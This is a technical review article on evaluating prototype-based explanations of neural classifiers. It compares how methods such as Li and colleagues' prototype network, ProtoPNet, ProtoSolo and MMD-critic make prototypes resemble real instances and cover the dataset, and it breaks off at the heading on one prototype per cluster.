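# Evaluating prototype-based explanations of neural classifiers: why prototypes must resemble data instances and represent the whole dataset

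## What a prototype explanation is and what it assumes

A neural classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs or heart traces, into a fixed list of classes. Each answer results from so many small calculations that nobody can find the reason for it by inspecting the program. A prototype explanation instead presents a few representative examples that the input resembles. For example, it might explain that a bird is classified as a sparrow because it resembles the sparrows shown. This is a form of case-based reasoning, which settles a new case by comparing it with earlier ones.

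An instance is a single item in the dataset, such as an image or a time series (a sequence of measurements, like an electrocardiogram). A prototype is a point that represents many instances and that the user sees as an example. Researchers disagree about how close a prototype must be to a real instance and how much of the dataset a set of prototypes must represent. Evaluators must settle both questions before they can score prototype methods against each other.

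### Inside a prototype classifier

In 2018, Li, Liu and colleagues described a network whose layout many later methods share, in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. They trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The first part of the network, the encoder, turns the 784 pixel values of an image x into a vector z of 40 numbers, each between 0 and 1. The space of all such vectors is the latent space. Distances in this space are more useful than distances between raw pixels because the encoder learns together with the rest of the network, and so learns to place images near each other when that helps to classify them.

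Fifteen prototypes, p₁ to p₁₅, lie in the same latent space. Each is itself a vector of 40 numbers, which starts at a random position and moves during training. The prototype layer computes the squared distance from the encoded image to every one of them:

d_j = ‖z − p_j‖²

A weight matrix W then combines the fifteen distances into one score v_k for each class k, and a function called softmax turns the ten scores into probabilities that add up to one:

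v_k = Σ_j W_kj d_j

P(class k) = exp(v_k) / Σ_l exp(v_l)

Because the layer measures distance rather than similarity, a large negative weight means that a prototype is strongly tied to a class. A large distance from the prototype of a 6 lowers an image's score for class 6 a lot, while a small distance lowers it only a little. The last component, the decoder, turns a latent vector back into an image. The network doesn't use the decoder to compute its answer, but without it the user would see only lists of 40 numbers.

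Li and colleagues followed one test image, a handwritten 6, through these steps. Three of the fifteen prototypes decode to pictures of a 6 and appear to reflect different writing habits. Two have a loop that ends at the bottom, and the third has a loop that ends more at the side. The encoded image lay at squared distances of 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41 from these three. The next nearest prototype, a 0, was at 0.70, and the farthest, a 3, was at 1.69. The network gave class 6 a probability of 99.99%. A user who sees the digit beside the three decoded 6s can see the explanation, which is that the digit is classified as a 6 because it is near these prototypes.

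That sentence is incomplete, because the classification depends on the image's distances to all fifteen prototypes. Multiplying these distances by the published weights gives class 6 a score of about 24.3, against 10.2 for the runner-up, class 0. The twelve prototypes that are not 6s, most of them far from the image, together contribute about 34 points to the class 6 score. The three 6s subtract only about 9, because the image is so near them. That nearness is decisive here. If the image were at a distance of 1.5 from each of the 6s, with the other distances unchanged, the 6s would subtract about 49 points and class 6 would lose.

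Also, not every prototype belongs to a single class. One of the fifteen decodes to a 2, but its most negative weights are for class 7 (−4.82) and class 8 (−4.14), followed by class 2 (−2.69). Li and colleagues point out that hiding the tail makes the image look like a 7, and joining two of its endpoints makes it look like an 8.

With the prototype layer, the network classified 99.22% of the digit test images correctly, almost the same as the 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network. The gap was somewhat wider on a second task, judging the viewing angle of rendered cars, where the prototype network scored 93.5% and the ordinary network 94.2%.

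In the simplest version of the design, each class has one prototype and W is fixed at minus the identity matrix, so the classifier chooses the class of the nearest prototype. This version makes it easy to picture the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes from one class to another. Between two neighbouring prototypes, the boundary is the flat surface of points equally far from both. Learned weights can shift and curve that surface in the latent space, and the encoder bends it further in the space of images. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of explanation by example, shows prototypes in the dense zones of each class and counterfactuals next to the boundary. A counterfactual is the closest instance that the model classifies differently.

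### Parts, wholes and explanations added afterwards

The prototypes of the digit network stand for whole images. ProtoPNet (2019) instead uses part-prototypes, each of which stands for a piece of an input, such as a beak or a wing. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on such models, explains the mechanism. The encoder turns a photograph into a grid of latent vectors, one for each patch. The network compares every part-prototype with every position in the grid and keeps only the best match for each. A final layer then adds up the matches with positive weights. The resulting explanation is "this beak looks like that beak". The difference between whole-image prototypes and part-prototypes affects what resemblance can mean, since a part-prototype may match a real patch exactly and still resemble no whole instance. Elhadri and colleagues distinguish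 the two terms in a footnote but, for brevity, write "prototypes" throughout.

In both designs, the comparison with prototypes is a step in computing the answer. Explanations that are part of the model itself are called ante-hoc. A post-hoc explanation is a separate account built for an already trained classifier. Li and colleagues object that one can easily construct several convincing post-hoc accounts of the same decision that contradict each other, none of them correct.

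Prototypes can be post-hoc too. Poché and colleagues describe methods that cluster instances in the latent space of a trained model and select prototypes there, as well as methods that select prototypes from the data without using a model. Prototypes chosen without a model summarize the dataset. They become informative about a classifier only when someone runs the classifier on them and studies the outputs.

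### The two assumptions and their sources

Li and colleagues call the word "prototype" "overloaded" and define it for their own work. They take a prototype to be "very close or identical to an observation in the training set" (the resemblance assumption) and the set of prototypes to represent the whole dataset (the coverage assumption). They built both assumptions into the network, with one term in the training objective for each.

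The two assumptions are independent. Fifteen copies of one real 6 would resemble the data but fail to cover it, while fifteen blurred averages spread evenly over all the digits would cover the data without resembling it. Resemblance applies to each prototype separately and keeps the user from mistaking an artefact of the decoder for a typical case. This is a real danger in the digit network. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (Narayanan and Bergen, 2024) notes that nothing guarantees that a decoded prototype is a realistic image. Coverage applies to the whole set and guards against a selection of genuine examples that leaves out whole regions of the data.

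Seven years later, in *From Confusion to Clarity*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) adopted both assumptions for ProtoScore, a benchmark that automatically scores trained prototype models, with a focus on time series. They hold that "certain assumptions are necessary" before one can define metrics for prototypes. Each prototype must match some instance in the data exactly or very nearly, and the prototypes together must stand for all of the data. They credit the same idea to Li and colleagues in their introduction, but cite Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* when they state the assumptions for the benchmark.

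Molnar's definition is stricter because it requires a prototype to be an actual instance, not just to resemble one closely. Poché and colleagues also use only real instances, because these are plausible by definition, whereas a generated example may be unlike anything in the data. Molnar also describes a single prototype as representative of all the data, although the accompanying illustrations place several prototypes at the centres of different clusters, so that they cover the data as a set. ProtoScore uses the looser definition, under which a prototype only has to resemble an instance. In its notation, prototypes are points in the latent space that coincide with encoded instances only in some methods.

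Throughout this line of work, the two assumptions are part of the definition of a prototype. That is legitimate, and Li and colleagues are open about defining the term this way ("for us, a prototype is"), but a definition cannot establish that other kinds of prototypes explain a classifier less well.

### Rival meanings

The best-known rival comes from few-shot learning, the task of recognising new classes from a handful of labelled examples each. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, encode the available examples of a class, which they call its support set S_k, and take the average:

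c_k = (1/|S_k|) Σ f(x_i), summed over the examples x_i in S_k

This average is the prototype, one for each class, and the most probable class for a new input is the one whose prototype is nearest. The definition does not require a prototype to resemble a data instance. With a single support example, the average is that example, but otherwise it need not coincide with any instance, and nothing in the training pushes it towards one. The definition does provide some coverage, because under squared distance the mean is the best single representative of the points it summarises. But one point per class cannot represent the several ways people write a 6.

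In zero-shot learning, a classifier has no examples of a new class and works from a description of it. Snell and colleagues use an encoding of that description as the class's prototype. Such a prototype does not resemble a data instance, and its coverage cannot be assessed because the new class contributes no instances for it to represent.

Li and colleagues mention another usage, in which a prototype may be a convex combination of several observations (a weighted average with nonnegative weights that sum to one). The class mean is the special case in which every observation in the class has equal weight. This usage also drops the requirement that prototypes resemble data instances, and it does not guarantee that they represent the whole dataset, since they may all lie in one part of it.

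These usages have not converged since. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed prototype methods in medical imaging up to November 2026 and found inconsistent terminology across few-shot learning, interpretable models and federated learning (training across several institutions that do not share their data). Of the 101 core papers analysed, only 26 offer explicit explanations by parts or cases, and four of those test whether the explanations are faithful to the model. Most of this literature therefore uses prototypes to learn from scarce or scattered data, and researchers had no reason to require that a clinician could look at them.

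### Why a score needs a fixed meaning

Suppose that a class consists of two instances, at positions 0 and 10 on a line, and may have only one prototype. The mean, at 5, has a total squared distance of 25 + 25 = 50 to the two instances, while either instance, taken as the prototype, has a total of 100. A score for how well one point summarises the class therefore ranks the mean first. A score for resemblance ranks it last among the points from 0 to 10, because it is the farthest from its nearest instance. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things that a prototype could be for. Allowing two prototypes would remove the conflict, since both instances could serve, but an explanation has to stay short, and a real dataset has far more variety than two points.

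An evaluator who doesn't specify what "prototype" means ends up treating differences in purpose as differences in quality. Low resemblance to data instances is a defect in a prototype meant to be shown to users, but it is irrelevant in one meant only to classify new bird species from a description. ProtoScore partly checks prototypes against the clusters of the data in latent space, which measures quality only if prototypes should represent those clusters. A method that deliberately places them elsewhere will score badly, and an evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether the placement was intended or a failure.

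To address this problem, Monke and colleagues exclude methods that optimise prototypes for closeness to the decision boundary, such as those in work by Wang and colleagues. They argue that these prototypes do not represent the dataset.

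## How a prototype is tied to a real instance

Nothing in the basic design of a prototype network makes prototypes resemble data instances, since training moves each prototype only to reduce classification error. To tie a prototype to a real instance, designers can penalise its distance from the data during training, replace it with an encoded instance afterwards, choose instances as prototypes directly, or leave the prototype unchanged and show the user the nearest training image.

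### A penalty on distance

Li and colleagues added this term to the training objective of their digit network:

R₁ = (1/m) Σ_j min_i ‖p_j − f(x_i)‖²

Here m is the number of prototypes, f is the encoder and the x_i are the training instances. R₁ is the squared distance from a prototype to its nearest encoded instance, averaged over the prototypes. Training minimises R₁ together with the classification error, the decoder's reconstruction error and another term, R₂, which is meant to make the prototypes cover the dataset. In the digit network, every term except the classification error had a weight of 0.05.

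Finding the true nearest instance would require encoding all 55,000 training images at every step, so Li and colleagues search only the current minibatch, a random sample of 250 images. The nearest image in a sample can't be closer than the nearest in the whole set, so this never underestimates the distance. But the nearest instance differs from batch to batch, so successive batches pull the prototype towards different neighbours, and it will tend to settle among them rather than on any one. The batches also contain randomly distorted copies of the digits instead of the originals.

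The user sees the decoded image, but R₁ acts only on the vector behind it. Li and colleagues connect the two by arguing that if the decoder is a continuous function, two very close vectors should decode to similar images. However, continuity doesn't determine how close is close enough. R₁ also encourages closeness without guaranteeing it, because it is an average and only one of four terms in the training objective. Training can therefore leave a single prototype far from the data if that reduces the other terms enough.

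### The car experiment

To show what R₁ and R₂ contribute, Li and colleagues used their rendered cars, which are colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each car appears at 11 angles, from −75° to 75° in steps of 15°, and each angle is a class. The training set holds 169 cars (1,859 images) and the test set 14 (154 images). The network had 11 prototypes, as many as there are classes. Li and colleagues decoded them for four versions of the objective:

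| Terms in the objective | What Li and colleagues saw in the decoded prototypes |
|---|---|
| R₁ and R₂ | Realistic cars, all in the same "average" colour |
| R₂ only | Pictures that do not look like real observations |
| R₁ only | Prototypes that do not fully represent the inputs, some of them similar to each other |
| Neither | Pictures that do not look like real images |

Li and colleagues judged these pictures by eye. They did not report the distance from each prototype to its nearest car, or ask outside raters who didn't know which network produced each picture. The difference between cars and non-cars is large enough to see without these precautions, so the experiment supports the claim that this network needed R₁ to get realistic pictures. It can't show how much weight R₁ needs, or whether the result would hold for other datasets and decoders.

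It also doesn't show that the successful prototypes match particular cars. The prototypes all share one colour, while the cars in the dataset come in many, which suggests that they don't. Li and colleagues infer that the network learned that colour is irrelevant to the angle. Their prototypes for a set of clothing images also lost stripes, collars and texture. These pictures resemble a kind of car or shirt, which is a looser standard than the one in Li and colleagues' definition.

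On this task, the prototype network classified 93.5% of the test images correctly, against 94.2% for a comparison network that had no decoder and used an ordinary fully connected layer in place of the prototypes. The difference therefore reflects the whole interpretable design, not R₁ alone. It is also only one image out of 154, with 144 correct answers against 145. On the training images, the accuracies were 98.2% and 99.8%.

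### Projection onto a training patch

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, the paper that introduced ProtoPNet, report that the decoder approach fails to produce realistic prototypes for natural images. They dropped the decoder and made each prototype identical to something in the data. Training first moves the prototypes freely. Then comes projection, which replaces each prototype p_j of class k with the nearest encoded patch from the training images of that class:

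p_j ← argmin ‖z − p_j‖, over all encoded patches z of class k

Finally, training adjusts the last layer. In the network for 200 bird species, each species had ten prototypes and each photograph gave a 7-by-7 grid of patches. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) still uses projection to turn abstract vectors into examples that a person can inspect.

Projection makes a prototype identical to a patch of a real image only in the latent space. To show the prototype as a picture, Chen and colleagues run the source photograph through the network, enlarge the 7-by-7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and draw the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of values. That rectangle is an estimate of what the latent patch represents, and Elhadri and colleagues list inaccurate visualisations among the obstacles to interpreting these models. Projection can also produce duplicate prototypes, because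 two vectors with the same nearest patch become identical.

Moving the prototypes also changes the classifier. Chen and colleagues proved a theorem about when an answer survives the move. For an image that the network classified correctly beforehand, the prediction stays the same if all of these conditions hold:

- For every prototype, the image patch nearest to it before projection is still the nearest afterwards.
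- Every prototype moves only a small fraction of its distance from that patch. A parameter δ between 0 and 1 sets the fraction. For prototypes of the correct class, the distance itself must not exceed √(1 − δ).
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m′.
- A class's score is the plain sum of the similarities to its own prototypes, with zero weight on all others.
- The best class leads the runner-up by at least 2Δ, where Δ = m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)).

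The last condition is hard to meet. With ten prototypes per class, the required lead is between 13.9 and 16.2 for every permitted δ, so it stays large even when the prototypes barely move. At a lead of 13.9, the network gives its first choice about a million times the probability of its second. ProtoPNet also breaks the condition on weights the first time it projects its prototypes, because the weights between a prototype and the other classes are −0.5 until the next training stage drives them towards zero.

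So the theorem can't certify a typical prediction of a trained ProtoPNet. Chen and colleagues claim only that it gives "some theoretical understanding" of why moving the prototypes a short distance does little harm. To keep the moves small, they rely on the earlier training, which includes a loss term that pulls at least one patch of every training image close to a prototype of its class.

### Leaving the vector free

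Peng, He and Chen (2025), in *ProtoSolo*, argue that projection is both harmful and unnecessary. It changes the network abruptly, they say, and costs accuracy. Their alternative keeps the vector where training left it and shows the user the training feature nearest to it. They compared the two procedures on bird and car photographs, for ProtoPNet and for their own model, which scores each class by its single best-matching prototype:

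| Model and dataset | Accuracy with projection | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 86.1% | 89.9% |
| ProtoSolo, birds | 74.8% | 74.9% |
| ProtoSolo, cars | 89.1% | 89.5% |

Only the 3.8-point gain for ProtoPNet on cars is large, and there is reason to doubt it. The bird figure for ProtoPNet with projection, 79.2 ± 0.1, matches the one Chen and colleagues published for a smaller encoder (ResNet-34), but Peng and colleagues used ResNet-50. Elsewhere in their paper, a ProtoPNet with one prototype per class reaches 87.7% on cars, apparently with projection, which is higher than the ten-prototype version in the table. The projected ProtoPNet results may therefore come from earlier work under other conditions. The ProtoSolo rows look like a fairer comparison, and there projection lowers accuracy by only 0.1 and 0.4 points.

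Peng and colleagues also measured how far the free vectors lay from the training features that would illustrate them. For ProtoSolo, the distance was 0.01 on both the bird and car datasets. For ProtoPNet, it was 1.36 on birds and 1.16 on cars, with cosine similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. They describe all these as close matches.

By the triangle inequality, an input's distance to the free vector can differ from its distance to the displayed feature by as much as the gap between the two. A gap of 0.01 makes no practical difference, but a gap of 1.36 does. ProtoPNet converts a distance d into a similarity of log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant, so a distance of 1.36 gives a similarity of about 0.43. In Chen and colleagues' worked example, the head of a test woodpecker scores 6.499 against its prototype. On this scale, the displayed feature would hardly match the prototype it illustrates.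 This method guarantees that the user sees a real image, but not that the network compared the input with that image, and the user can't judge the difference unless the designer reports the gap.

### Selecting instances outright

Picking prototypes from the data avoids both the jump and the gap. The usual choice is a medoid, the member of a cluster with the smallest total distance to the other members. With squared distances there is a short way to find it. For a cluster of n points x_i with centroid c, and any candidate y,

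Σ_i ‖x_i − y‖² = n ‖y − c‖² + Σ_i ‖x_i − c‖²

The second term doesn't depend on y, so the medoid is the instance nearest the centroid. *Example or Prototype?* (Obermair, Fuchs and colleagues, 2022) compares its own method with an explanation-by-example method that clusters the instances in the last convolutional layer of a trained classifier and shows the instance nearest each cluster centre.

Selecting a whole data instance as the prototype gives the strongest guarantee of resemblance, because it requires no decoder or cropping. But a method like this one is post-hoc, so its examples are typical cases in the classifier's latent space, not steps in the classifier's reasoning. A real instance also has its own noise and peculiarities, and the user cannot tell from the picture which features are typical of the cluster and which are unique to that instance.

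### Near in latent space, unlike to the eye

All of these methods except choosing an instance directly rely on distance in the latent space. Every later comparison between a new input and a prototype also uses this distance, whereas a person compares the images themselves.

A prototype vector that works well for classification may decode to an image that people can't easily interpret. *AutoProtoNet* (Sandoval-Segura and Lawson, 2022) adds a decoder to the few-shot networks of Snell and colleagues, which use class averages as prototypes. With five classes and five examples of each, the network classified 32-by-32-pixel photographs with 80.16% accuracy, compared with 80.31% without the decoder. Yet the decoded prototypes were "generally too blurry" to help a person decide whether the model had learned the class properly. Sandoval-Segura and Lawson attributed this partly to the low resolution,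 and found the images comparable in quality to those from a plain autoencoder, a network trained only to reproduce its inputs. The blur may therefore come from the decoder rather than the prototype, but the image alone isn't enough to determine which.

Projection removes the need for a decoder, but the method still relies on latent distance. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether two patches are close in a ProtoPNet's latent space exactly when they look similar to a human. They trained three networks on the bird photographs, each with a different encoder, and found both similar-looking patches that were far apart and different-looking patches that were close together.

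In one experiment, researchers took a photograph of a bird that the network classified correctly and a prototype that it matched to a sensible part of the image, such as a head prototype matched to the bird's head. They then searched for faint noise that would move the match elsewhere, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255 of its range. The altered photograph looked the same to a human, and the network still named the right species, but it now matched the head prototype to the bird's belly, with an even higher similarity than before.

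In the other experiment, which involved no adversary, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when data come from different sources. They then tested the networks on images of those species with and without compression. The two versions look nearly identical to a person, but the similarity to the prototype dropped sharply without compression. The networks had learned to use the traces of compression, which an explanation of the form "this head looks like that head" does not show.

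Hoffmann and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples and don't report how often they occur. They describe their paper as a "call for caution", and note that training on perturbed images makes ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. Even so, the results show that projection, which makes the prototype a real patch, can't ensure that the input resembles that patch in a way a person would recognise. Elhadri and colleagues add that a similarity score doesn't show whether colour or shape produced it. They suggest changing one property of an image at a time, such as its colour, and checking whether the prototype still responds.

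### A zero that counts towards "not zero"

A prototype can also look right and lie in the right place while its weights favor the wrong class. García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) studied this in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* by extending Li and colleagues' network. They stacked four prototype layers, using the distances computed in each layer as input to the next, and kept R₁ and R₂ in every layer. The network classified the ten handwritten digits with 98.05% accuracy. Its first-layer prototypes decoded to clear digits, but those of the third and fourth layers decoded to shapes that a person could hardly tell apart.

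They then copied the deepest prototypes into a network with a single prototype layer and froze them, so that training could change only the encoder, the decoder and the final weights. Accuracy remained comparable. As a check, they repeated this with frozen random vectors and, unexpectedly, again got comparable accuracy and sharp pictures of digits. If an arbitrary vector can decode to a clean digit, the rest of the network must have adapted to the vector, so a sharp picture is weak evidence that the prototype itself has learned anything.

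In a simpler task, telling zeros from all other digits, García-Cuesta and colleagues found a prototype that looked like a zero but belonged mostly to the other class. They balanced the two classes and used 80% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The four-layer network, with four prototypes in its last layer, was 99.48% accurate. Copying those four into a single-layer network raised the accuracy to 99.83%. One of them now decoded to a clear 0, and the twelve test images nearest to it were all zeros, all correctly classified. Yet when they converted the final weights into shares for each class, this prototype belonged 66% to the class "others". They warn that such a prototype could act as a decoy.

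The mismatch is real but smaller than the figure of 66% suggests, since it corresponds to a difference of only about 0.66 between the prototype's two weights. The weights multiply distances, so the prototype adds almost nothing to either class's score for an image very close to it, and the other three prototypes determine the result. This explains how the twelve zeros could be classified correctly. It also makes it hard to accept García-Cuesta and colleagues' further claim that this zero carries the decisive signal for "others".

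The resemblance assumption holds in this case, since the prototype looks like a zero and lies among zeros. But the prototype's vote doesn't match its appearance, and Li and colleagues' design leaves the link between the two to training. Their own digit network had a milder example, a prototype that looks like a 2 but has its most negative weight for class 7. ProtoPNet keeps the link much tighter by assigning every prototype to a class, projecting it only onto patches of that class and starting with a positive weight for that class alone. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* called the paradox "inherent to the architecture itself" in its July 2025 preprint but "potentially intrinsic" in the published article, which fits the evidence better.

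### Real examples against synthetic ones

The resemblance assumption also implies that realistic prototypes make better explanations, which Obermair and colleagues dispute for time series. A real heartbeat or sensor signal contains noise, so someone shown one as an example has to guess which bumps matter. A synthetic prototype can leave the noise out. Their method makes such prototypes by clustering the latent space of a separately trained autoencoder and decoding the cluster centres.

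They tested the idea on students and research staff working on safety-critical systems. Participants saw two explanatory signals for each class, produced by one of three methods, and used them to label 15 heartbeats and 15 artificial sensor signals. After filtering, 73 participants and 2,190 answers remained:

| What participants saw | Heartbeats | Artificial signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded cluster centres (Obermair and colleagues' method) | 75.8% | 82.7% | 79.3% |
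| Real instances nearest the cluster centres | 68.1% | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Decoded prototypes learned with the classifier | 64.3% | 70.1% | 67.2% |

The decoded cluster centres did best, but they beat the real instances by less than the real instances beat the other synthetic method. The study therefore doesn't show that synthetic examples are inherently better. It also doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because the real instances came from the classifier's latent space and the decoded centres from an autoencoder's. A test of realism alone would need to compare a decoded centre with the nearest real instance in the same latent space.

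The margins are also less certain than they look. Obermair and colleagues computed their confidence intervals as if all answers were independent, although each participant gave 30. Among people who took a second survey, practice alone raised scores by 6.8 points on heartbeats and 5.1 on artificial signals, about as much as the 5.5-point gap between the two best methods. Among participants without machine-learning experience, the real instances scored slightly higher on the artificial signals, 80.0% to 78.5%.

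A more tightly controlled comparison, on photographs, favours real examples. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied feature maps, internal channels of an image classifier that respond to particular patterns. Participants saw reference images for one feature map and chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The references were either real photographs or synthetic images optimised to activate the map as strongly as possible.

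Participants chose correctly 92 ± 2% of the time with real photographs and 82 ± 4% with synthetic references, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and, on correct answers, about 3.7 seconds faster. The first experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 found the same advantage for both laypeople and experts. The advantage persisted when participants saw a single reference image, with 73% correct for photographs and 64% for synthetic images.

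Borowski and colleagues defend testing on real images, even though this may unfairly favour real references, because such explanations are meant to predict how a network treats natural inputs. They acknowledge that their test photographs came from the extremes of activation, which makes the task easier, and that they tried only one method of synthesis. They also studied the behaviour of single feature maps, so the result applies to class prototypes only by analogy.

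The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Borowski and colleagues' synthetic images came from a search for maximum activation, which can end far from the data. Obermair and colleagues decoded the centres of clusters of encoded instances, so their prototypes started near the data but lost detail in decoding. Together, the results give some support to the looser form of the resemblance assumption, that a prototype must stay close to real instances, but not to the stricter form, that it must be a real instance.

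Visual resemblance isn't enough, though. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) compared real pictures of concepts with pictures from three text-to-image models. The generated pictures looked roughly like the real ones, but removing the concept affected the classifier only about half as much, with average importance scores of 0.013 to 0.016 against 0.031. The scores varied widely from picture to picture, so the averages are a poor guide to any single one.

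This matters for methods that have no real instances to show. *ProDG* (2026) generates its prototypes without access to the data, and participants in its user study rated, from 1 to 5, how similar each generated prototype looked to the input image. These ratings can't reveal this kind of discrepancy, because participants see the images but not how the classifier responds to them.

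## How a set of prototypes is made to represent the dataset

Researchers have turned the coverage assumption, that the prototypes together represent the dataset, into several formulas, which can favour different sets of prototypes.

To see the differences, suppose a class has 100 instances on a line: 45 at position 0, 45 at position 1 and 10 at position 3. The 10 at position 3 could be digits written in a rare way or cases of a rare form of a disease. The explanation can include at most two prototypes.

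### A small average distance

Li and colleagues built coverage into their digit network through the term R₂:

R₂ = (1/n) Σ_i min_j ‖f(x_i) − p_j‖²

Here n is the number of training instances, f is the encoder and the p_j are the prototypes. R₂ is the squared distance from an instance to its nearest prototype, averaged over the instances. R₁, the term for resemblance, instead uses the distance from each prototype to its nearest instance. A prototype far from every instance therefore raises R₁, and a group of instances far from every prototype raises R₂, but either can happen without changing the other term.

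If the prototypes may lie anywhere, the lowest R₂ in the example comes from placing them at 0.5 and 3. The 90 instances at 0 and 1 are then at a squared distance of 0.25 from the nearest prototype, and the other ten are at zero, so R₂ = 22.5/100 = 0.225. But no instance lies at 0.5. If the prototypes must be instances, three pairs remain:

| Prototypes | R₂ |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | (10 × 4)/100 = 0.40 |
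| 0 and 3 | (45 × 1)/100 = 0.45 |
| 1 and 3 | (45 × 1)/100 = 0.45 |

The best pair is 0 and 1, which leaves the rare group without a nearby prototype. The strict form of the resemblance assumption thus excludes a group that free placement would have represented. Under the looser form, 0.5 may count as close enough to the data, and then the two assumptions don't conflict.

A small change in the data would reverse this result. Leaving out the rare group adds 4 to the total for each of its members, so with 12 members instead of 10 it would add 48, and one prototype would move to position 3. The same would happen if the ten instances lay beyond about 3.12. Under R₂, a minority gets its own prototype when its size and squared distance outweigh the gain from describing the majority more finely, so a group that is both small and only moderately unusual can be left without one. A criterion based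 on the largest distance from any instance to its nearest prototype would favor either of the other pairs, since that distance is 1 for them and 2 for prototypes at 0 and 1.

R₂ has a further weakness inside a network because training changes the encoder as well as the prototypes. If the encoder halves every distance in the latent space, R₂ falls to a quarter of its value, even though each prototype still represents the same instances. So R₂ values from different networks are comparable only if their latent spaces have the same scale.

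### Covering every instance within a radius

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, start from a different idea. They draw a ball of radius ε around each prototype and call an instance covered if it lies inside the ball. A good set for a class covers as many instances of that class as possible, covers as few instances of other classes as possible, and is small. These aims add up to a cost:

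cost = Σ_i ξ_i + Σ_i η_i + λ × (number of prototypes)

For each data instance i, ξ_i is 1 if no prototype of its own class covers it and 0 otherwise, and η_i is the number of prototypes of other classes that cover it. The parameter λ is the penalty for each additional prototype. If the prototypes must cover every instance and the classes are ignored, choosing prototypes becomes the set cover problem of finding the smallest collection of sets that together contain every point.

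With ε = 1.5, a prototype at 0 covers the instances at 0 and 1, and one at 3 covers the rest. The rare group gets its prototype because moving the first prototype closer to the majority would not improve coverage. With ε = 0.5, each position needs its own prototype. If only two are still allowed, prototypes at 0 and 1 cover 90 instances, and the rare group is again left without one. So set cover protects rare groups only when the radius is large enough for a few prototypes to cover the majority.

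Bien and Tibshirani don't fix the number of prototypes in advance, so it also depends on λ, the penalty for each prototype. At ε = 1.5, a prototype at 3 reduces the other penalties by 10 and adds λ, so it is worth adding whenever λ is below 10. The default λ in Seldon's *alibi.prototypes* package, which implements the method, is 1/N for N candidate instances. With this default, a prototype is worth adding if it covers even one extra instance and none from another class. This favours covering every instance, including outliers and wrongly labelled ones.

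This method differs from R₂ in two ways. The term η_i penalises prototypes near instances of another class, so the method tends to keep prototypes away from the places where classes meet. The method also needs only the dissimilarities between instances and does not average the instances, so it works for data that have no natural representation as vectors. Bien and Tibshirani apply it to protein data in which the samples are strings.

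The drawback is that set cover is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Bien and Tibshirani rely on approximations. This difficulty may matter less now. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) estimate that solving such integer programs has become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, including gains from better hardware.

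### Matching the distribution, and showing what is missing

Representation can also mean that the prototypes have the same distribution as the data, as a good sample of voters has the same mix as the electorate. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, use this meaning in a method called MMD-critic. It selects prototypes z_1 to z_m from the instances x_1 to x_n so as to minimise the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

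MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(z_i, z_j) − (2/mn) Σ k(z_i, x_j) + (1/n²) Σ k(x_i, x_j)

The kernel k measures similarity. It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance. The first term is the average similarity among the prototypes, so near-duplicates raise MMD². The middle term lowers MMD² when the prototypes are similar to many instances. The last term depends only on the data. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes the search, which starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the instance that lowers MMD² most.

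With the kernel k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²), MMD² in the example is 0.017 for prototypes at 0 and 1, but 0.34 for 0 and 3 and 0.35 for 1 and 3. The pair that omits the rare group at 3 therefore matches the data much better. Each of two prototypes counts for half the set, so a prototype at 3 would make a tenth of the class look like half of it. The best set includes no instance at 3 until it has five prototypes.

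Kim and colleagues conclude that prototypes are rarely enough by themselves, and add criticisms, which are instances that the prototypes don't capture. A function called the witness function finds them:

w(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, x_i) − (1/m) Σ k(x, z_j)

It is large and positive where the prototypes underrepresent the data, and strongly negative where they overrepresent it. With prototypes at 0 and 1, its value is −0.068 at 0, −0.067 at 1 and +0.099 at 3. The first criticism is the instance with the largest absolute value, which here is a member of the rare group. The user sees two typical cases and one labelled as atypical, which accurately represents this class.

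With criticisms added, the prototypes no longer have to cover the whole dataset alone. The evidence that this helps people is limited but favourable. According to *SAMOSA* (2025), a paper on choosing which data to label, participants in a pilot study by Kim and colleagues classified most accurately when they saw both prototypes and criticisms. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), the criticisms for a collection of small photographs include aeroplanes with unusual shapes or on white backgrounds, which lets a reader infer that most aeroplanes in the collection are airliners photographed against the sky.

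*MARGIN* (2017) notes that criticisms often include boundary cases and outliers as well as instances from thinly sampled regions, so a criticism isn't always a member of a neglected group. A user shown an odd heartbeat as a criticism can't tell from the picture whether it reflects a rare condition or a loose electrode.

### One prototype per cluster

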